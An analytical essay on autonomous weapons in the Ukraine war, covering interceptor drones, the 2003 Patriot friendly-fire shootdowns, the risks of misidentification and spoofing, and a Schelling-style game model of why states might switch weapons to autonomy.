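Ukraine relies heavily on interceptor drones, small aircraft that chase and destroy other drones for far less than the price of an air defence missile. Fedorov, then defence minister, said they destroyed more than 33,000 Russian drones of all types in March 2026, about twice the February total and more than 1,000 a day. Serial production of one model, the Octopus, began only in November 2025, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung.

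In June 2026 Ukraine announced an interceptor drone that, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Next-generation interceptors*, automates 95% of the cycle from launch to destroying a Shahed. The operator watches the targets in real time, selects one and gives the command to engage. The system then flies to the target, identifies it, tracks it and attacks it. The developer went from a prototype to successful combat tests in the Kharkiv region in less than a year. The ministry does not explain what the 95% measures, and its description is hard to reconcile with Ukraine's official prohibition on AI in the final stage of an interception.

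The interceptor is semi-autonomous because a person still selects each target, but it has a good deal of latent autonomy. Its software can already recognise a Shahed, which is the hard part of making it autonomous. Its developer would still have to replace the operator's selection with a rule, such as attacking every Shahed in a given part of the sky.

Such a change would probably alarm few people, because a Shahed stands out against the sky and Ukraine has closed its airspace to civilian flights. It would not carry over easily to attacks on the ground, where an interceptor's software would be of little help in telling a military truck from a farmer's.

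### From defence to attack

Altmann and Sauer give several reasons why weapons that shoot down missiles and shells automatically meet little objection. People may have too little time to react, the targets are inanimate, and the weapons sit on a ship, a trailer or a fixed site, where they repeat pre-programmed actions within tight limits. Sharkey adds in Scientific American that people switch them on in an emergency. His examples are Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, and the German Mantis gun, which shoots down mortar shells. American policy exempts some defensive weapons of this kind from senior review. These reasons support one another, and the case for autonomy changes when some of them no longer apply.

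Counter-fire is the nearest extension of automatic defence against shells. A system that tracks an incoming shell can also calculate where it came from and shoot back, and Altmann and Sauer warn that doing so automatically makes defence harder to distinguish from offence. The target is then a gun with a crew, possibly in a schoolyard, rather than a shell. Speed is also a weaker argument for automating counter-fire. If a mortar crew needs two minutes to pack up and leave, and the return fire takes 30 seconds to land, the defender has 90 seconds to decide, enough for one judgment even by Sharkey's standard.

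Speed is also a reason to use autonomy against targets that appear only briefly, such as a missile launcher that leaves cover, fires and hides again. The Israeli Harpy already works this way against radars, which may transmit only briefly. Sharkey places it on the border between accepted defences and fully autonomous weapons because it cruises in search of radars ahead of an air attack. Tank crews have a similar interest in speed. Bruce Jette, a US Army acquisitions official, said in 2019 that a targeting system for tanks was "a lot faster than me."

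Hesitation usually harms a defender more than an attacker. A ship's crew may lose the ship by waiting too long, whereas a drone operator loses a chance to attack. Delay is more serious when the target is a missile launcher, because one that escapes may fire again and kill people. That concern applies much less to supply trucks, but a rule that lets software attack "fleeting targets" would probably cover both.

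Attack and defence are no longer distinct when two swarms face each other. Altmann and Sauer imagine rival swarms close to each other during a crisis. Software on each side would have to react to signs of an attack within a split second, by evading or by firing before it lost its own drones. An operator could not react that fast, and there would also be a danger of a runaway exchange between the machines. Both sides in Ukraine already use drones against drones. Russia says its hand-launched Sokol-I interceptors hit several aerial targets a day (Rozouvan, 2026, *Russia's Sokol-I interceptor used against Ukraine's Leleka, Blyskavka, Hornet UAVs*). But a crew launches these aircraft to hunt individual drones, so a battle between swarms remains hypothetical.

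Altmann and Sauer report that in 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, said the United States would delegate authority to machines only for things faster than human reaction time, naming cyber and electronic warfare. Missile defence and a fight between swarms would pass this test. Counter-fire and the hunt for mobile launchers mostly would not, because they leave a person minutes, or at least tens of seconds, to react.

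### Where decision time limits success

Automating decisions helps a defence stop more attackers only if decision time is the limit. As a rough guide, a defence can stop no more than the smallest of three numbers: the attackers it has time to judge, the interceptors it has in stock, and the attackers those interceptors can reach. The ship in the earlier example could judge four missiles out of ten. If it carried only three interceptors, it would stop at most three, whether a person or a machine gave the order.

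Ballistic missiles leave defenders very little time, but Ukraine's main problem in stopping them seems to be a shortage of interceptors, which more autonomy would not fix. In April 2026 the spokesman of Ukraine's air force said that only the American Patriot could reliably shoot them down and that Ukraine desperately needed more interceptors for it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

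Jet-powered drones also seem at first to call for faster decisions. Russia launched 180 of them in 2025 and 1,400 between January and mid-June 2026, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine's drone hunters can't keep up with Russia's fastest drones*. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Increases Jet-Powered Drone Attacks on Ukraine Eightfold, Launching 2,800 in August* reports about 2,800 launches in August alone. Ukraine's prime minister warned that Russia might launch 6,500 in November, according to Myronyshena's *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November* (2026).

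Jet-powered drones get through far more often than slower ones. Katola (2026) reports in *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds* that a third evaded interception in October. On the night of November 15, Ukraine stopped 55 of 77 jet-powered drones (71%) and 76 of the 81 others (94%), according to air force figures given by ABC News. One night is a small sample, but it fits the October figure.

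Jet-powered drones seem hard to stop mainly because of the limits of interceptor drones. A Ukrainian commander quoted by Defence Blog said that interceptors could not reliably chase jets flying above 300 km/h because they were too slow and their batteries ran out. Quicker decisions would help a little by allowing earlier launches, since a slower interceptor can hit a Geran-4 only from ahead and the Geran-4 covers about 4 km in 30 seconds. Ukraine is mostly adding hardware, including F-16s, anti-drone turrets and more interceptors, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Can Hit 600 KM/H*.

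Decision time rarely limits attacks on fixed targets, because the attacker chooses when to strike. In September 2019, 18 drones and seven cruise missiles overwhelmed the air defences of two Saudi oil facilities and halved the country's crude output. The drones probably flew to coordinates that people had programmed beforehand, according to Scientific American.

Human decision time is most clearly the limit when defending ships against missile salvos or bases against rockets and mortar shells, and in future fights between swarms. Armed forces already have automatic defences against these attacks on ships and bases. Speed alone is therefore a weaker reason to switch on autonomy in other weapons than thousand-drone raids might suggest, and the shortage of pilots is probably the broader pressure.

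If Ukraine fields interceptors fast enough to catch a Geran-4, however, the seconds an operator takes will matter more than they do now. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a longer-term version of this worry, which some American writers call "hyperwar", in which combat speeds up until people cannot follow it. Armed forces then remove people from decisions to keep pace with an adversary, even if they would rather keep them involved.

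### Approval in advance

A commander who cannot judge each target within seconds can approve attacks beforehand for a set area and period. For example, the order might allow drones to attack any armoured vehicle within a 5 km square during the next half hour.

A drone with such an order is still autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions. The order moves the human decision to an earlier moment, when the commander knows less about what will be there. How much this matters depends on how quickly the area changes. Suppose civilian vehicles enter it at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance that at least one enters within *t* hours is

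1 − e^(−*t*/10)

Where a civilian passes every ten hours on average, the chance that one arrives is about 5% during a half-hour approval and 45% during a six-hour one. On a road where a civilian vehicle passes every ten minutes on average, the chance is 95% in half an hour. Approval in advance therefore preserves most of a commander's judgment on the open sea or along a front that civilians have left, as long as the period is short, but very little of it on a busy road. A narrow description of the target can also help. A ship's gun that fires only at objects approaching at several hundred metres per second will rarely fire at a civilian one.

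Advance approval is especially problematic in a crisis that has not yet become a war. Human crews can follow a broad instruction such as "defend the border without starting a war", and they can disregard an order that no longer makes sense. Autonomous systems do what their programmers specified, so leaders who deploy them limit their own options, CNAS argues. Once a war has begun, leaders have already decided to fight, so they lose less by fixing a weapon's response beforehand.

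Short approvals also take up commanders' time. If each approval lasts half an hour, a commander responsible for ten areas would have to renew one every three minutes, day and night, and would soon be as overloaded as the operators. Six-hour approvals would cut the work from 480 renewals a day to 40, but would raise the risk to civilians.

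## Reasons to keep a person in control during war

Jamming, fast attacks and a shortage of pilots are reasons to let software choose targets, but commanders also have reasons to refuse. The software may attack its own side, mistake civilians for soldiers or hit decoys. A wrong strike may also widen the war, anger an ally or lead to a commander's trial. The best-documented case of friendly fire by an automated weapon occurred during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

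### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The American Patriot air defence system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on the system, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot watches lower and busier airspace, and when the Army fielded it in 1984, it issued guidance that crews should not use automatic mode.

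Patriot could already operate autonomously, and only an order kept crews from using that mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles because the Scuds left too little time for people to manage each step. The Army was delighted with the results. In 1992 Hawley argued for caution with automatic mode, by his account without success.

On the night of March 22, 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait tracked a British Tornado jet descending towards its base. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the battery's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria covered missiles from all over the world, although the crew needed to recognise only the few that Iraq might have. The battery sent an electronic friend-or-foe query and got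 no answer, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power without warning its crew. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler query that every coalition aircraft could answer. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew saw little of the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the pilot and navigator. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

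Commanders then had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before any launch, but the computers stayed in automatic mode. Later in the campaign, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the officer directing a battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only meant to prepare. But a ready launcher in automatic mode could fire on its own, and the first one available did. Its missile found no ballistic missile, homed on a nearby US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot.

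A person was nominally in control during both shootdowns. In the first, the computer made the error and people launched the missile, while in the second, people removed the last safeguard without realising it. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The Army also admitted in a briefing that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had eroded crews' skills in tracking aircraft, according to *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003).

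The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine threatening Iraqi ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition sorties. Patriot engaged all nine missiles and probably stopped every one. It also mistakenly fired on coalition aircraft twice, which is roughly once per 20,000 sorties but 18% of its 11 engagements. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles amid the same air traffic, two mistaken engagements would have been about 0.2% of the total. Automatic fire therefore looks much worse when enemy targets are rare than under the heavy missile attacks that, according to the board, would require it.

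After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence. Patriot units fired no more missiles in that campaign. Hawley says the decision effectively made Patriot useless, since a ballistic missile may arrive before a battery can get permission to fire. He says it was luck that no more missiles came. The Air Force still held the authority to fire when he wrote in 2017. The Army added checks to its firing procedure and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But it lengthened training very little, and crews still made similar mistakes in tests that departed from the script.

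Commanders tightened human control in the middle of a war, over a weapon that depends on speed more than almost any other. This is the clearest evidence against the idea that war only loosens that control. But the choice was easy, because the coalition was winning and Iraq fired no more missiles. An army under nightly bombardment could not have given up its missile defence so readily.

People make the same kind of mistake without an automatic mode. In a third incident in 2003, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents, attributes the airliner shootdown and the Patriot shootdowns partly to flaws in how the armed forces acquired and developed software.

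### Mistaken identity and deception

Targets are harder to identify on the ground than in the air. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, quoted in the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, says recognition software can tell a tank from a person but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. One cause is that most of Ukraine's footage for training the software comes from cheap analogue cameras. Both armies also drive many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, and infantry carry no transponders.

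Recognition software typically gives each shape a probability of being a target, and an autonomous drone attacks when that probability passes a set threshold. A higher threshold means fewer attacks on the wrong thing but more missed targets. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, an officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces says that AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests regularly missed targets that good pilots could see. Lancelot Systems, a German company working with Ukraine, says its model identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty. If that means up to one identification in five is wrong, no commander with friendly tanks nearby could safely let the model choose targets.

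The enemy can make autonomous weapons err more often. After Operation Spiderweb, Russia repainted its aircraft and put tyres on them. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, told Euromaidan Press that this might confuse a drone that compares the aircraft with a stored image. A trick that fools one drone will fool every drone running the same software, whereas a pilot who has wasted a drone on a decoy can warn other pilots. Captured drones also help the enemy, as with the readable code in the Zaporizhzhia wreck discussed in Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026). An army that knows which shapes a drone looks for can build dummies with those shapes or cover up the real targets, at least until the other side retrains the software.

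Spoofing could be worse, because it may turn the weapon on its owner. Michael Boyle, who studies drone warfare at Rutgers University, told RFE/RL that soldiers might become far more reluctant to use loitering munitions if an enemy caused friendly fire by hacking them or faking their signals. A drone with no radio is harder to hijack this way, but an enemy could still mislead its camera, and nobody would be watching to notice.

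### Escalation, liability and allies

Even software that recognised targets perfectly could strike one that its government wanted to spare. The Kyiv Independent sees no chance that Ukraine will soon let its long-range drones choose their own targets, because they spend so much time over Russian cities, where mistakes could endanger civilians. Escalation is a similar concern. If a drone looking for radars struck one that Russia uses to warn of nuclear attack, Ukraine would face the consequences of a decision its leaders had not made. There is little public evidence that this fear restrains commanders, since governments seldom explain which targets they avoid and why.

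The law gives individual officers a reason for caution. An attacker must distinguish fighters from civilians, weigh the expected civilian harm against the military gain and take precautions. Small Wars Journal argues that these duties require human judgment and that commands remain responsible for the systems they use. A commander who sends out drones to search for targets may therefore have to justify an attack that nobody specifically decided on. After the F-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had readied the launchers, saying he should have stopped the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Such cases give other officers a personal reason to distrust automatic modes, but only if they expect an investigation.

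Allies can object as well. In a letter to the US defence secretary, Senator Gallego's office (2026) warned that friendly fire or civilian deaths caused by hastily fielded autonomous weapons could lead allies to deny the United States bases and overflight rights. Adversaries might trigger such incidents to bring this about. The letter cites no case of this happening. After the Tornado shootdown, British and American investigators shared their evidence openly, and the alliance survived. But Britain was fighting in the same war, and a country that only hosts American bases might be less forgiving.

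Ukraine depends on foreign weapons and money, so it has more to lose from angering an ally than the United States does. But its partners do not all discourage autonomy. Lancelot is German, and the Kyiv Independent describes a test in which an American reconnaissance drone photographed a car and sent the pictures to a cheap Ukrainian attack drone, which used its own software to find the car.

### Who chooses targets in Ukraine

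After years of heavy jamming, people still choose nearly all the targets in Ukraine. CSIS counts three to six people behind a typical strike with a single FPV drone: pilots, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack. Euromaidan Press spoke to more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts in the spring of 2026 and concluded that drones able to navigate, detect, select and strike without a pilot did not yet exist. CSIS writes that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on board a drone, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Both can be true only if end-to-end autonomy requires much more than full autonomy, such as planning the whole mission.

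New Ukrainian tools save labour but leave the choice with a person. *Ukraine's new Hryfon Zakhid runs the whole drone chain on one screen* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a mobile app that lets one operator assign targets to drone crews from a tablet. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian bomber drone unit, has put one pilot in charge of a five-bomber raid to save manpower.

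The known exceptions are very small compared with the hundreds of thousands of drones that Ukraine uses every month. They include tests in Crimea that Fedorov described and an unconfirmed test near Bakhmut in 2024 that Kokhanovskyy described. In the Bakhmut test, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, ten quadcopters with no link to an operator hit a couple of soldiers and a truck.

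The people who build and command these weapons mostly say they do not trust the software enough to let it operate without a person in control. Andriy Chulyk, co-founder of the Ukrainian drone guidance company Sine Engineering, told the Kyiv Independent that his firm is not pursuing full autonomy. He pointed out that Tesla had spent ten years and enormous sums on self-driving without making a product people could be sure of. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said AI is in use almost everywhere but can make mistakes.

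In CSIS's *Adapting Under Fire* (2026), the transcript of a public discussion, Oleksandr Vorobiov, deputy chief of air defence in Ukraine's Third Army Corps, said that a person should always have the last word, because otherwise "we'll be in 'Terminator'". His American hosts probably liked hearing that. His corps also loses little by keeping a person in control, because it had destroyed up to 9,000 targets in seven months, about 40 a day, with roughly 5,000 people working in air defence.

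Ukrainians disagree about whether ethics should matter in decisions about autonomous weapons. UNITED24 Media reports that some see the ethical debate as a peacetime luxury. Euromaidan Press found many Ukrainians, and even Russians, uneasy about these weapons, particularly if misidentification could lead to friendly fire.

Andrew Hoskins, a University of Edinburgh professor who studies AI and war, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument" because operators come under pressure to defer to the machine. This describes the Patriot crews, whom the Army trained to trust their system. It applies less to FPV pilots, who have usually found the target on camera before any software locks on to it. Hoskins also says a country facing an existential threat will use whatever means it can.

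### If the software gets better

Many people in the industry think that humans remain in control in Ukraine mainly because the technology is immature. A drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Walrus" told Euromaidan Press that both sides already had autonomous targeting but did not use it widely, and that he expected more adoption within 18 months, or by late 2027. The officer who complained about missed targets called improvement "just a matter of time". Merlin Hipp, Lancelot's founder, expects the next version of its model to match the best pilots. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, hopes autonomy will multiply Ukraine's FPV forces by 100, although he says mass deployment is still far off. Hipp and Azhnyuk have products to sell, and Bondar suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in drones.

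Most of the reasons Ukrainians give for keeping a person in control are probably temporary. Chulyk and Syrskyi doubt the software's reliability, so their doubts would fade as it improved, and Ukraine's restraint so far is weak evidence of what it will do in 2028. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that battlefield incentives will completely end targeting by humans.

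The improvement will be uneven, though. Recognising a tank by its shape is easier than telling a fighter from a civilian, or a wounded soldier from one about to shoot, because those distinctions depend on what the person is doing. Better cameras and computers also cost money, which armies hesitate to spend on a drone that flies once.

If software outperformed human operators, some of these reasons would become reasons to switch on autonomy. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* argues that requiring a person to approve every interception in a mass drone attack can already lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire under preset rules. Where operators are too slow, a commander worried about casualties would have a reason to let the system fire without approving each shot.

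### As a war worsens

The two trends do not affect every reason in the same way.

| Reason for human control | As the war worsens | As software improves |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly fire | Weaker against mass attacks, stronger where the two sides' forces mix | Weaker |
| Harm to civilians | Weaker where civilians have left, little changed in towns | Weaker for attacks on vehicles, more slowly for attacks on people |
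| Decoys and spoofing | Stronger, as the enemy captures and studies more drones | Uncertain, since deception improves too |
| Control of escalation | Weaker once leaders have little left to hold back, unless nuclear use is near | Little changed |
| Legal liability | Weaker if leaders fear defeat more than prosecution | Weaker if software errs less often than people |
| Dependence on allies | Stronger for a state that needs more help | Weaker |

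The law protects wounded soldiers as well as civilians, and wounded soldiers remain on the front line after civilians have left. The absence of civilians from much of the front line makes it easier to justify letting drones attack any person they find there, but the drones would find many people who could no longer fight. Viktoriia Honcharuk, a former combat medic who spoke alongside Vorobiov, said that drones had pushed evacuation vehicles up to 15 km back from the front, and that on her last visit to the positions, medics could not reach the wounded at all.

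Of the reasons to keep a person in control, escalation control depends least on technology, because leaders' choices about which targets to spare would be the same however well a camera worked. This reason is also likely to be strongest in a war's first days, when leaders may still hope to keep the fighting limited. Other reasons for caution are strong then too, because allies have not yet decided how far to go and nobody has tried the software against the enemy's real equipment and decoys. A missile battery whose radios had not yet arrived shot down the Tornado in the opening days of the invasion. The reasons for caution are therefore strong just when, according to the argument, jamming and fear of the enemy should push governments to switch on autonomy.

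## Fear that the adversary will switch first

A government with reliable links and plenty of operators might still switch on autonomy because it expects its adversary to do so. If it trusted the adversary to hold back, it would hold back too. Its decision depends on how likely it thinks the adversary is to switch and how much it would lose by switching second.

### The switching game

Suppose two states are at war, or close to it. Each can keep its weapons under human control ("hold") or turn on their autonomy ("switch"), and must choose without knowing what the other has done. The table gives invented payoffs for one state, and the other's follow the same pattern.

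| | The other state holds | The other state switches |
|---|---|---|
| **This state holds** | 0 | −9 |
| **This state switches** | −1 | −3 |

A state that switches alone loses 1, because the harm from its software's mistakes and its allies' objections slightly outweighs the gain from extra hits. If both states switch, each loses 3. A state that holds while its adversary switches loses 9, the worst result.

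Let *p* be the chance that the other state switches. Holding is then worth −9*p* on average. Switching is worth −1 × (1 − *p*) − 3*p*, which simplifies to −1 − 2*p*. Switching is the better choice when

−1 − 2*p* > −9*p*

which means when *p* is above 1/7, or about 14%. A state would therefore switch even if it thought the odds were five to one that its adversary would hold.

The threshold is low because holding when the other side switches is a much worse mistake than switching needlessly. A side that switches needlessly loses 1, while a side that holds when the other switches loses 6, the difference between −9 and −3. The threshold is the smaller loss divided by the sum of the two, 1/(1 + 6).

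The reasons for keeping a person in control raise the threshold, which is how likely the adversary must be to switch before a state would switch too. Suppose friendly fire lowers a state's payoff by a further *k* whenever it switches, whatever its adversary does. The threshold becomes (1 + *k*)/7. A government that sets *k* at 2 would wait until it saw a 43% chance of the other side switching, and one that sets it at 6 or more would never switch out of fear.

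Two states with the payoffs in the table can settle into either of two stable outcomes. If each is confident that the other will hold, neither has a reason to switch. If each is confident that the other will switch, both switch and lose 3, although both would have preferred that neither did. Reassurance therefore helps, because both can hold if *p* falls below 1/7 on both sides.

If switching alone is worth +1, perhaps because jamming has made piloted drones nearly useless, the expected value of switching is (1 − *p*) − 3*p*, or 1 − 4*p*. This is better than the expected value of holding, −9*p*, at every value of *p* from 0 to 1. A state would switch even if it were certain that its adversary would hold, so fear is not needed to explain the switch, and reassurance would not prevent it. Both states end up at −3 when they could have had 0, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

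The danger shrinks if a state that holds can switch within minutes of its adversary. If this raises the payoff for holding alone to −4, switching is better when −1 − 2*p* > −4*p*, so the threshold rises to 1/2. A government would then switch only if it thought its adversary was more likely than not to do so.

### Schelling's burglar

The American economist Thomas Schelling worked on a similar problem in the 1950s, when Washington and Moscow each feared a surprise nuclear attack. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) imagines going downstairs at night with a gun to investigate a noise and meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot first in self-defence, thinking that the householder is about to shoot or that the householder expects the burglar to shoot.

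Schelling described a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", in which a temptation too small to make either side attack might grow as each worries about the other's worries. Two states could give up human control of their weapons in the same way, even if both prefer to keep it. One prepares to switch to autonomy in case the other does. The other learns of the preparations and becomes more likely to switch, so the first state's fear becomes justified.

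Schelling wanted to know whether calm, calculating players would really behave as this intuitive idea suggests. He had first taken up the question in a RAND Corporation paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). He gave each player a fixed chance of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or by accident, and let both players know these chances. Peace was worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, and being the victim of one −0.5. If both attacked at once, each got 0. With these payoffs, a player should attack only if the other's chance of attacking by mistake is above one half.

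He found that the players' fear of each other either left the risk of attack unchanged or made attack certain. If each player had a 20% chance of attacking by mistake, both still preferred not to attack, and both knew it, so each faced only the original 20% risk. If each had an 80% chance, both attacked at once.

The same happens in the switching game. Suppose both governments know there is a 10% chance that the other's weapons will switch regardless of policy, because a field commander might disobey orders. Both hold, because 10% is below 1/7. At 15%, both switch. Both also switch if only one government is unreliable. If the first has a 15% chance of switching regardless of policy and the second has none, the second switches to protect itself, and the first switches because it expects this.

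Fear can build up gradually only if at least one side responds by becoming *more likely* to act, without firmly deciding whether to. Schelling's burglar and householder do this if they shoot out of nervousness. Suppose, for illustration, that each government's chance of switching is 5% plus four fifths of the chance it gives to the other switching. Starting from 5%, the chance rises to 9%, then to 12% and 15%, and levels off at 25%. A government that began well under the 1/7 threshold passes it in the third round. If each government's chance rose by as much as the other's, the rise would not level off.

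Schelling showed that imperfect warning systems can have this effect even on governments that are not nervous and calculate carefully. A radar crew determined not to miss an attacking aircraft will sometimes mistake a seagull for one. When an attack seems more likely, it makes sense to demand less evidence before responding, but doing so causes more false alarms and gives the other side more to fear. An army trying to tell whether enemy drones still have operators must also decide how much evidence to demand, and it has much less to go on than a radar crew.

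Schelling also considered a committee whose members have different thresholds for attacking and whose attendance depends on chance. As the danger grows, a majority for attack becomes steadily more likely. A war cabinet is probably more like this committee than like a single calculating player.

Scholars disagree about whether governments have behaved this way in real crises. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a Texas National Security Review essay on Schelling's legacy, argues that he and his colleagues often relied on a simplistic reading of history. They thought the kinds of weapons states had, and how they deployed them, were the main cause of unwanted wars. If political aims matter more, two hostile states could face each other for years with autonomy ready to use without either switching it on.

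### How much a head start is worth

Schelling's model fits nuclear weapons better than drones. A successful surprise attack destroys bombers on their runways, and the victim cannot get them back by attacking the next day. Switching on autonomy lets a force hit more targets from then on but destroys nothing by itself, and the advantage lasts until the other side switches too.

In the jamming example, with 20% of links surviving, letting software take over after a lost link added 0.16 hits per drone. At that rate, an army that flies 1,000 drones a day would gain roughly 160 hits a day by switching. Its head start would give it about one extra hit if its adversary followed after ten minutes, and roughly 3,360 if the adversary followed after three weeks.

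A state whose adversary switches first can follow within minutes if only an order or a setting kept its weapons from operating autonomously, but it may need weeks if it still lacks the software.

The switching game can take this delay into account. Suppose a state that held and then followed loses the 3 that both states lose when both switch, plus an amount *r* for each day it was behind. If it was behind for *T* days, the threshold for switching first becomes

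1 / (1 + *r* × *T*)

The next table applies this formula to two invented fights. The loss from being behind is 2 a week on a slow front and 1 every ten minutes in a fast battle, perhaps between two fleets.

| Time needed to follow | Slow front: switch first if *p* is above | Fast battle: switch first if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99.8% | 50% |
| 1 hour | 98.8% | 14% |
| 1 day | 78% | Less than 1% |
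| 3 weeks | 14% | Less than 1% |

On a slow front like Ukraine's, a state that could switch within an hour of its adversary would have almost no reason to switch first out of fear, because it would lose very little by waiting. Fear would still give it a strong reason to *prepare* the switch, because switching weeks after its adversary would be dangerous. Fear of the adversary is therefore a much better explanation for why armies on such a front build latent autonomy than for why they would use it.

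Preparation on both sides could be reassuring. Schelling draws an analogy to two business partners who distrust each other and each put a padlock on the vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, he writes, the other should buy it, because otherwise they cannot do business together. By the same reasoning, a state is safer if its adversary could catch up quickly, because the adversary then has less reason to go first. However, governments are unlikely to help an enemy with its targeting software.

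Recent events in Ukraine fit the slow-front column. Three months after Russia's reported tests of autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia began, people on both sides still chose nearly all the targets. If Ukraine's payoff for being second had been anywhere near −9, its commanders should have rushed to switch. This evidence is limited because the Russian tests were small and Ukraine was already running its own.

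A brief lead would matter more in four situations.

The advantage of switching first is clearest in a short battle where neither side can replace its losses during the war, such as an exchange of missiles and drones between fleets. A side that loses a ship in the first hour cannot recover it by switching on autonomy in the second.

Swarms facing each other at close range are another case in which a state may fear that its adversary will switch first. Altmann and Sauer describe this as a "use-them-or-lose-them situation", in which the slower swarm may not survive long enough to catch up. They also expect states to be tempted to attack first because swarms are cheap, are hard to defend against and put no soldiers at risk. But a state could gain the advantage of attacking first without switching to autonomy before its adversary. Altmann and Sauer expect these effects only between adversaries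 that both have such weapons.

Weapons may also be easier to destroy before their owner activates them. The National Interest's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014) suggests that an adversary might want to strike them while they are still easy to find. The owner, knowing this, might activate them early, which could lead the adversary to activate its own. But the article notes that autonomous weapons on alert at their bases seem at first to give an adversary no more reason to strike than similar weapons under human control. Some special weaknesses, such as relying on a few exposed centres to program every mission, are avoidable.

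The last situation involves weapons that are already out of contact. A government can follow an adversary's switch within minutes only if its order reaches the weapons, and jamming may block it. This hardly matters for a quadcopter that flies for fifteen minutes, because the crew can change the setting on the next one. But an underwater drone that loses contact during a month-long patrol keeps the setting it left with. A government that expects to lose contact with such drones has a reason to allow autonomy before they leave port, even while it withholds autonomy from other weapons.

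Autonomy probably offers only a temporary lead. Altmann and Sauer doubt that any state could keep its lead for long, since rivals can copy or steal software. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) argues that military AI will spread faster if it comes from commercial research and resembles civilian software. The first state to use a new targeting mode also gives its adversary wrecks to study, as Russia did in Zaporizhzhia.

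### Officials who worry about rivals

The best-known official statement of this fear comes from Robert Work, the American deputy defence secretary who wanted to let machines decide only where people are too slow. At the Washington Post on March 30, 2016, he said that the United States might face "a competitor that is more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how best to compete, according to AFP's *No plans for killer US military robots... yet* (2016). The NZ Herald's report on the same event adds that Work thought autonomous weapons might appeal to authoritarian regimes because they leave the power to act with a handful of leaders.

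Work thought some governments might want to switch whatever the United States did, which would make *p* high in the switching game. In Schelling's burglar story, by contrast, each person is afraid but would rather not shoot. If Work was right about US competitors, American promises of restraint would do little to change their behaviour. He also said that the Pentagon would "reveal for deterrence" and "conceal for war-fighting advantage", which gives a rival reason to guess that the United States has more capabilities ready than it shows.

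Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, went further that August. He had seen an Israeli experiment in which a tank detected incoming fire, aimed its turret at the source, and waited for a person to pull the trigger. "It would take nothing to automate firing back," he said, according to Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (2016). He expected other countries to do it and thought the United States would be at a fundamental disadvantage if it did not.

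Three senior Army leaders disagreed with Kendall afterwards. One of them, Army Undersecretary Patrick Murphy, said the Army would not compromise on protecting civilians, even though its enemies did not share that value. A Pentagon spokesman then said that Kendall had never suggested changing American policy. Kendall was worried enough to raise his fear in public, but the Pentagon's first response was to reaffirm its limits. He was also speaking in peacetime, when holding back put the military at little disadvantage.

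The article about Kendall quotes General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asking who wants to cross the line first, as if he had meant lethal robots. An earlier report, Breaking Defense's *DepSecDef On Boosted Humans & Robot Weapons* (2016), shows that he was talking about putting microelectronics into human beings, so the quotation is weaker evidence than it looks.

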